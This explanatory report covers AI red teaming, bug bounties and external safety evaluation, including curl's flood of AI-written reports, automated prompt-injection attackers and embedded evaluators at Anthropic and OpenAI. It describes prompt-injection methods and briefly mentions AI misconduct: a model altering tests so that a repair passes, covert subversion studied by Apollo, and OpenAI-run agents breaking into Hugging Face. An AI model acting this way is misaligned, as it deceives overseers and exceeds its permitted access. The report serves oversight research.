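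The choice of testers matters too. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes, and that applicants without connections may never hear back. They think this may be partly because there are too few staff for too many applications. Even if nobody acts dishonestly, a company that mostly admits people it knows could end up with fewer awkward findings. Letting universities or nonprofits choose the testers would help, but less so if the company decided which of those organisations could take part.

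The company whose system was tested often settles disputes over reports. OpenAI's own bounty teams assess reports to its safety bounty, so the company that would have to pay for a flaw also decides whether it counts. OpenAI has good reasons to be fair, since it wants to hear about flaws and testers can take their time elsewhere. But a tester whose report is rejected cannot easily tell whether the decision was sound. An outside reviewer could check a sample of rejected reports.

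The Illinois rules on conflicts of interest cover the auditors of large AI developers, not the people who run contests or bounties. Public rankings have a similar gap, and the companies that own the models have the most to gain from a high rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* points out that a model's owner can rig votes for it more easily than anyone else, because the owner can keep a record of the model's answers and recognise them later.

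## What happens to open participation when AI writes the reports and runs the tests?

An open programme works only if somebody reads what strangers send in. If each report takes *t* hours to check and a share *v* of the reports is valid, staff spend

*t*/*v*

hours on each valid finding. At one hour per report, a valid finding costs 20 hours if 5% of reports are valid and about 6.5 hours if 15.5% are. Writing a plausible report used to take enough effort to put off most people who had found nothing. An AI model can now write a long, confident report about a flaw that doesn't exist in less time than staff need to read it.

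### Paying reporters to check their own work

A bounty that pays only for valid reports still gives people little reason to check a report before sending it. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) explain why with an economic model in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. If a researcher suspects ten flaws and two are real, sending all ten reports earns the same two bounties as checking them first and sending only the real ones, and takes less time. The researcher does best by sending everything, which leaves the company with ten reports to check instead of two.

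More generally, suppose a researcher has *D* suspected flaws and checks *k* of them. If a share *q* of the suspected flaws is real, the company receives *qD* valid reports and (1 − *q*)(*D* − *k*) invalid ones. Only the valid reports earn money, and their number doesn't depend on *k*, so the researcher has no reason to check anything.

Platforms already had two ways to reduce invalid reports in 2016. They could accept reports only from people with a good enough record, as HackerOne does with its Signal score, or limit how many reports each person could send. HackerOne said the two together had reduced the share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25%. Laszka and colleagues proposed a third, raising the bounty but deducting money for each invalid report. If the deduction is $50 and an unchecked report has an 80% chance of being invalid, checking it saves the researcher $40 on average. Researchers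 who can check it for less than that will do so, and the rest will send it unchecked.

They then calculated how much each policy would increase the programme's net benefit to the company:

| Policy | If all researchers are equally good at checking | If some are much worse at it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

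The deduction does best with a mixed group because each person can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas requiring a minimum accuracy holds everyone to the same standard. Laszka and colleagues chose the model's numbers themselves, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. They also found that every policy can backfire if the bounty is too low, because people stop looking for flaws.

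An older proposal was to charge people for processing their reports, but this was thought likely to deter too many of them. The bounty platform Cantina now does something similar. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), it takes a deposit with each report and keeps the money if the report is spam or low-effort AI output. It returns the deposit to researchers whose reports are rejected but were made in good faith.

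### How far ordinary software is a guide

The best records of how AI has affected open reporting come from ordinary software, because AI developers rarely publish how many reports their bounties receive or how many are valid. People reporting AI flaws should have the same incentive to send unchecked reports, and more reports should likewise mean more triage work, but the time each report takes probably differs.

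A flaw in ordinary code usually shows up every time someone repeats the right steps, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one test is weak evidence. OpenAI, for example, requires that a prompt injection work at least half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 16% chance of passing a test of five runs and a 5% chance of passing one of 20. Extra runs cost little, but somebody may have to judge whether each answer is harmful, which can require a biologist or a speaker of the right language.

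A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a company fixing a flaw in an AI model may have to retrain the model or add a filter. The filter may also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did after the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

### The curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019 and went on to confirm about 87 vulnerabilities through its bounty, for which it paid more than $100,000, according to The Stack.

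The share of valid security reports to curl fell sharply in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote in July that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports that a model had obviously written, and he suspected that AI had helped with many of the others. Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. A report therefore took 1.5 to 12 person-hours, which works out to 30 to 240 person-hours per genuine vulnerability. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up their time for the week.

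Stenberg found that the threat of losing reputation points on HackerOne didn't deter newcomers, who could open another account. He considered charging a refundable fee but thought it too hostile for an open project. Ending payments seemed more promising to him, although he expected also to lose some highly skilled researchers.

In January 2026 the curl team received seven reports within 16 hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 16 January that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

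The number of reports dropped substantially. But GitHub's system lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

Reports then began arriving faster than ever, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly above that before the flood of AI reports. Almost every report showed signs of AI help. The team received 18 reports on one day in May, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth two years earlier (weekly email, 18 May 2026).

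Better reports left the team with more work. It received about two reports a week in mid-2025 and more than one a day by late May 2026. If checking a report takes an hour, the checking time per valid finding fell by about two-thirds, but the weekly checking time rose from two hours to at least seven. Each valid report also needs a fix and a public warning. If those take ten hours per vulnerability, the weekly total, including checking, rose from about three hours to 18. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

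The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in a blog post that also announces twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because people could work on features again. He didn't know whether attackers had benefited, but no emergency had come up.

By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years. Most were minor, but one, fixed in October, was the project's first in three years to get the second-highest severity rating.

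### Which change caused the recovery?

Within a few months, curl ended the payments and switched platforms twice, and AI tools improved. When someone asked Stenberg what the project had done to get better reports, he replied, posting as bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

The timing supports Stenberg. The platform can't be the main reason, since curl received both its worst and its best reports on HackerOne. Ending the payments might explain why fewer people sent junk, but not why many more sent good reports without pay. In an informal poll on social media, people working on more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, though those projects hadn't all changed their rules when curl did.

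Ending curl's payments may still have helped to deter bad reports. The number of reports fell immediately afterwards, although the move to GitHub could also have caused this. GitHub kept paying for reports of flaws in its own products, and in July 2026 it was still trying to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports". The two programmes differ in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that money attracts bad reports. Curl could test this by bringing back payments for a few months.

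The skilled researchers don't seem to have left in large numbers. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 13 March 2026 that nobody reporting a flaw had questioned the lack of a reward. In Laszka and colleagues' model, people who earn nothing don't look for flaws, so the model leaves out whatever motivates curl's reporters. Some may want public credit. Others may be trying out AI tools, which have made looking for flaws so easy that people need little reward to do it.

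### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub split its bounty into an open programme and an invitation-only one, with new rates for reports sent from 27 July 2026:

| Severity of the flaw | Open programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those who qualify also get faster responses and work more closely with GitHub's engineers. The open programme is therefore also a way to find people for the invited one, much like Gray Swan's public contests.

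GitHub says researchers will earn more by submitting better reports, not more of them. The entry rules only partly fit this aim. Researchers can qualify with one critical finding or two high ones, either of which would earn $10,000 at the open rates, or with seven low ones, which would earn $1,750. If GitHub's prices reflect how much it values each finding, researchers who qualify through minor flaws contribute far less. Finding seven minor flaws may be useful evidence of persistence, but AI tools are particularly good at producing such findings.

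The open programme now requires a minimum Signal score, but newcomers can send up to four reports while they establish a record. A newcomer whose reports each have a 15.5% chance of being valid has about a 49% chance of submitting at least one valid report in four attempts. If each report has a 5% chance, that falls to 19%. The limit therefore turns away many people who would have found something with a few more attempts. It also caps the staff time that any one account can waste, although people can get around it by opening new accounts.

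### What entry barriers cost

Oyama and colleagues argue that rules against spam can hurt the companies they are supposed to protect. In their model, honest researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Deposits, caps and demands for proof place a burden on honest researchers, so some leave. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules don't affect them, and they find more of the flaws first. The company saves on triage and bounties but suffers more attacks.

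In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company gains from the rules if processing reports is expensive enough, and otherwise loses. The companies that would suffer most from an attack also lose most from the rules. A company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from them in this example, because it could already reduce the number of reports by paying less.

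Oyama and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the model, which is that it includes no junk reports. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of the rules and can't show whether GitHub or curl made a mistake. RAND, a research organisation, has also found that attackers and honest researchers often look for different flaws, in which case losing some researchers would help attackers less. But the point about who bears the burden of the rules also applies to AI, since someone who wants to misuse a jailbreak doesn't have to meet a bounty's entry requirements.

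If the model is right, organisers could also easily overlook the damage by judging the new rules on the quality of the average participant. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert wins more often, so average results per researcher improve while the programme as a whole finds less.

Oyama and colleagues offer a better test. A rule has certainly paid off if it saves more money than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of a successful attack. Suppose a rule saves $30,000 and the company loses one valid severe report. If an attack would cost $20,000, the rule was worth it. If an attack would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found that flaw.

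Bounty programmes can demand too much proof. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys to bounty programmes, and staff closed the reports because GitGuardian had not supplied proof that would have required it to carry out an attack. A jailbreak bounty that asked testers to prove that a model's weapon-making instructions work would have the same problem.

### Anthropic's two bounties

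Anthropic applies different admission rules to different kinds of flaw. In May 2026 it opened its security bounty, which covers flaws in its computer systems, to everyone. At the same time, it closed its older disclosure programme and directed people reporting flaws to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). People still had to apply to join its bounty for universal jailbreaks, under the terms it had published in March.

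The time it takes to judge reports may partly explain why some bounties limit entry. Under Anthropic's security policy on HackerOne, a report without enough detail for staff to reproduce the flaw earns no reward, so staff can reject a vague report quickly. A universal jailbreak takes much longer to judge, because someone with the right expertise has to read the answers to a set of biology questions. When Anthropic launched an earlier round of the jailbreak bounty in 2025, it limited entry partly to give participants timely feedback. The danger of spreading the answers is another reason to limit entry, and AI-written reports don't affect it.

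OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* has similar limits. It leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns and considers unlisted flaws only if they lead directly to harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them. The rule on unlisted flaws keeps triage manageable, but it would probably exclude a model's tendency to repeat a stereotype.

Curl has moved in the opposite direction for minor flaws. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report them in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits in posts including *curl on OSS-Scanner* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw. The project still keeps severe flaws private. An AI company could do the same with examples of bias or bad advice. Publishing jailbreaks would be much riskier, because any reader could copy them into a chat window before the company had a fix.

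### More reporters, but the same tools

AI has greatly increased the number of people who report software flaws. A GitHub manager quoted by Cyber Daily said that the number of people filing reports had more than doubled and that none of them filed more than about 3% of the total. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest in late 2025, by contrast, 11% of the participants made 88% of the attempts.

But the new reporters may be looking in the same places. Stenberg noticed that curl now gets duplicate reports too similar in detail for people to have written on their own, presumably because the reporters ran similar models on the same code. Many people also ask their models to look for similar flaws whenever curl announces one. A hundred people using one model may therefore provide coverage closer to that of one reviewer making a hundred attempts than that of a hundred reviewers.

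Curl's records allow a rough comparison of different searches:

| Who searched | What they reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reporters, first half of 2025 | About two reports a week | About 5% |
| Outside reporters, spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| A security engineer with a week to spend, around the start of June 2026 | 22 issues | One by 12 June |
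| Anthropic's automated scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | Five (11%) |

The engineer worked for Trail of Bits, a security company, and Stenberg assumed in his weekly email of 12 June 2026 that the engineer had used OpenAI's models. Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 described real problems. One of the other four was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The maintainers classed 36 of the 41 real problems as ordinary bugs and five as vulnerabilities, or 11% of all the reports. That share would have been higher under curl's earlier, looser definition of a vulnerability.

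Stenberg points out that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into, often by combining options in ways nobody would. Automated red teaming could have the same weakness if it finds thousands of strange prompts that make a chatbot fail but that no user or attacker would think of. A failure that a student notices while asking about her home town may matter more.

Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and knew of fixes for 629 (12%). Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery a security company traced to AI in the first half of the year, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

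### Can automated attackers replace a crowd?

In 2024, automated red teaming produced many attacks, but they varied little. OpenAI wrote that automated attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that didn't work. The company tried to fix this by having one model suggest goals and rewarding a second model for successful attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

Automated attacks became much more effective the following year. Nasr and colleagues (2025) let software revise its prompt injections in response to each defence instead of using a fixed list. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that this raised the success rate against 12 defences from almost zero to over 90%. Success against a fixed list of attacks was therefore little evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who adapts.

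Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think human red teaming may be close to its limit for some models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But companies have had time to learn from those old attacks, and the figure doesn't measure how often people would succeed if they could adapt to the new models.

The researchers then built an automated attacker that works somewhat like a contest, with several teams of AI agents, each given a suggested strategy. The agents see one another's best attempts and share notes with their teammates, and each team gets summaries of the other teams' notes. The researchers tested the attacker in 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking system is meant to make the assistant record health data instead. The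 attacker could reliably make even the most robust models follow planted instructions, and it did better when more capable models ran it.

These results aren't directly comparable with those from the contests. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than theft or fraud, and Google switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. The experiment still shows that a model isn't necessarily safe just because old human attacks rarely succeed against it.

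There is now a strong case that software is better than people at finding successful attacks, since OpenAI's automated attacker beat people by 84% to 13% on the replica of Gray Swan's contest. The cost of automated attacks depends on how robust the target is. FAR.AI's random search cost less than $300 per universal jailbreak on two weaker models but found none on the two strongest. OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6 would have cost about $1.4 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Gray Swan's late 2025 contest offered less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, though that excludes the organisers' costs and the unpaid time of people who won nothing.

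Variety is harder to judge. Kurakin and colleagues note that attackers trained by trial and error tend to produce similar attacks. This is consistent with the study of two automated tools, in which the larger collection of attacks gave worse protection. Giving each team its own strategy should make the attacks more varied. But Gemini also generated the scenarios, so the test covers only the situations in its output. More agents can search those situations more thoroughly, but they don't add any that Gemini left out.

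Software would probably have missed many of the local prejudices that people found in the Singapore contest, but it could have produced thousands of variations once someone had explained the first example. An organiser could therefore pay people for finding new kinds of failure and use software to find the variations. The software could also rerun each report and group duplicates before a person reads them, which would reduce the cost of triage without turning newcomers away.

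## How do access and confidentiality change the findings?

People or AI agents who attack a chatbot through its website learn only how the finished product responds, however many of them take part. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of questions about hacking, but a filter blocks 99% of its answers. Testers would get answers to 0.8% of the questions, the same as from an unfiltered model that could answer only 0.8% of them. The filtered model would be far more dangerous if somebody found a way around the filter, but testers could not tell this from their success rate.

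What reviewers can see limits which claims they can check. What they may publish limits how far anyone else can check their work.

### Levels of access

OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim a test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid. The claim determines how much access a reviewer needs. Each level of access in the table normally adds to the ones above it.

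| What the reviewer gets | A claim they can test | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Ordinary users can't easily get the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking it |
| A version without safeguards | The model would be of little help to an attacker who got past its safeguards | Why the model answers as it does, and whether it is holding back |
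| The model's raw reasoning | The model didn't behave well only because it recognised a test | Anything that affects the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning |
| The model's internals | A little extra training wouldn't bring out a dangerous ability | How the company trained the model and how its staff use it |
| Documents, data and staff | The company trains and monitors its models in the way it says it does | Whatever the company withholds or the reviewer doesn't think to ask about |

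Raw reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues note that the leading developers typically don't show it to users. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, and the program then passes every test. The reasoning might show that the model altered the tests instead of making the repair, but most outsiders wouldn't see it and would count the repair as a success.

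Some outside evaluators already get the first three levels. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to its code, training data, documents and internal test results. With the internals, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model on a few more examples to see whether an ability it seemed to lack appears. Casper and colleagues thought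 companies could limit leaks by having auditors work through restricted software or on secure premises, under legal obligations.

Part of this argument has weakened since 2024, because software that only sends prompts and reads replies has become very good at breaking models. But even a perfect attacker couldn't learn from a model's replies which behaviour the company had rewarded in training, or what the model had done on the company's computers.

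Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will assess four claims about "subversion" at OpenAI, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. A member of the public could test part of the claim about strong tests by using released models. But checking the claim about training requires records of what OpenAI rewarded, and checking the claim about internal use requires logs of what the models did.

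Reviewers can also get documents without being able to run experiments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of an Anthropic risk report and draws on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the report's public version. From this material alone, METR could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete.

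### Judging Claude Mythos Preview from outside

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave only selected organisations access, so that they could use the model to secure their software. Everyone else had to judge the claim from published evidence.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with finding flaws.

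Measuring how well a model exploits flaws takes different evidence from measuring how useful it is for finding them. An outsider can compare a model's score on a standard exploitation test with the scores of earlier models, if the developer reports it honestly. Judging its usefulness for finding flaws also requires knowing how many of its reports were false, how much the search cost, how much help people gave it and whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaws. The developer and its partners hold most of that information. Curl's maintainers later published this sort of evidence about Anthropic's automated scanner, but it covers only one project's experience with one tool.

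Wider release only partly solved the problem. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A member of the public who asks Fable 5 to break into a test system may therefore be measuring the weaker model's ability.

### Time as a form of access

A reviewer with excellent access for two days may not get far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

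The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The number of days reviewers have matters a great deal when a problem is rare. Suppose an AI agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 tasks, and a person can read the records of 100 tasks a day. Three people working for six days could read 1,800 records and would have a 16% chance of seeing at least one bad case. Six people working for four months, the size of Apollo's project at OpenAI, could read about 51,000 records and would have a more than 99% chance of seeing one.

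Reviewers also need time to change their minds. METR spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during the assessment. If METR had stopped after two weeks, it might well have published a different conclusion with the same access.

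### Instructions

Two teams with the same access and time may still find different things because their instructions differ. The people Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much direction testers should get. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions directly in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*.

The study began with a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 used software. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, whether they contained examples and whether they defined harm. Participants in one exercise were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while those in others were given a named risk and a list of its subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

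The experiment started with five sets of instructions for human testers, one each from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that area, the middle version specified loss of life, and the most detailed version added step-by-step instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3).

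The testers in this experiment were AI models, not people. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each of 45 instruction sets, software refined them, and the researchers tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the results. The researchers varied only the instructions and the target.

| Feature of the instructions | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
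| How precisely they named the harm | Very broad and very specific instructions did better than those in between |
| Length | Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones |
| Examples | Higher success rate |
| Explicit definition of harm | Lower success rate |

These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large, because with 22,500 attacks a simple test could detect a difference of little more than one percentage point between two halves of the data. The patterns appeared again when the researchers used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

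The findings on length, examples and definitions are also less certain than they might seem from the number of attacks, because these features came from only five original texts. That makes it hard to separate the effect of a text's length from the effects of its other features. The effect of definitions may also be specific to AI testers, since a safety-trained model may become more reluctant to attack after reading a detailed definition of harm, whereas a person might find the definition helpful.

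A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better coverage, since testers told to get one particular recipe may produce many successes of the same kind. The experiment supports Feffer and colleagues' recommendation to publish the instructions along with the results, which would take little effort. Without the instructions, a reader can't tell whether testers found no bias in a chatbot because there was little to find or because nobody had asked them to look.

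### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

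In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Infobae's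 *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague in the same field, except about the restricted topics.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. An evaluator therefore has to earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish freely. This is understandable for a company worried about leaks, but it means the evaluators with the most freedom will be those Anthropic already knows well.

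OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The other terms vary:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data and records | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
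| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed for such assessments | Under the general terms |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with raw reasoning, and transcripts of earlier tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
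| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs by studying models' internals | Researchers working with OpenAI's models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of METR and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

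Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic had made the same point about standards two months earlier in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

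Access to staff matters most for problems that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system often crashes at weekends. At OpenAI, Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo may suggest others. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let Apollo say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

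This rule has a reasonable purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong. But if Apollo reports that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something about monitoring, readers can't tell whether the gap conceals a minor misunderstanding or a serious failure. Apollo's agreement offers some further protection. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons but agreed not to conceal it just because it looks bad. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach of that promise, because a document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.

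### What redaction removes

Confidentiality can keep much of what evaluators find out of the public report. During a three-week test with deep access in July and August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

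METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which was separate from the work of the six embedded staff, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the missing parts. METR said it had seen no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this, and readers can't examine its reasoning.

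Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what caused the speed-up were commercially valuable and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His argument is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so is information about how to speed it up. But the argument is less reassuring because it also favours a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

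The same study shows what deep access can add. METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

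The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", wasn't false, because 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No one could have made that judgement from the public report alone.

METR reported a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had reported earlier, and attributed the difference to including newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Transluce's agreement prevents publication of results about internal-only models. A similar rule would have kept this comparison out of the report.

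### What bounty hunters and contestants may share

People who join Anthropic's jailbreak bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that lets them say little more than that they take part. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

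The confidentiality agreement stops participants from sharing dangerous answers, but it also covers harmless facts. A participant who had spent 200 hours on the filters without success couldn't say so, although this would reassure the public and be of almost no use to an attacker. A participant who thought the company had graded a report unfairly couldn't describe what had happened either. The figures on hours and successes from Anthropic's earlier bounties are public because Anthropic chose to publish them.

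Gray Swan divided the data from its late 2025 prompt-injection contest between several groups:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart | All the competition data |
| Each participating developer | All attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full set of 2,679 benchmark attacks |
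| The public | The test software without the attacks, plus 95 successful attacks on one open-weight model, Qwen |

The public received 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks, or about 1%. These aren't representative, because Dziemian and colleagues released only attacks that hadn't worked on any closed model. Someone who tried them on the contest's closed models might conclude that attacks rarely transfer between models. But in the full data, the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model.

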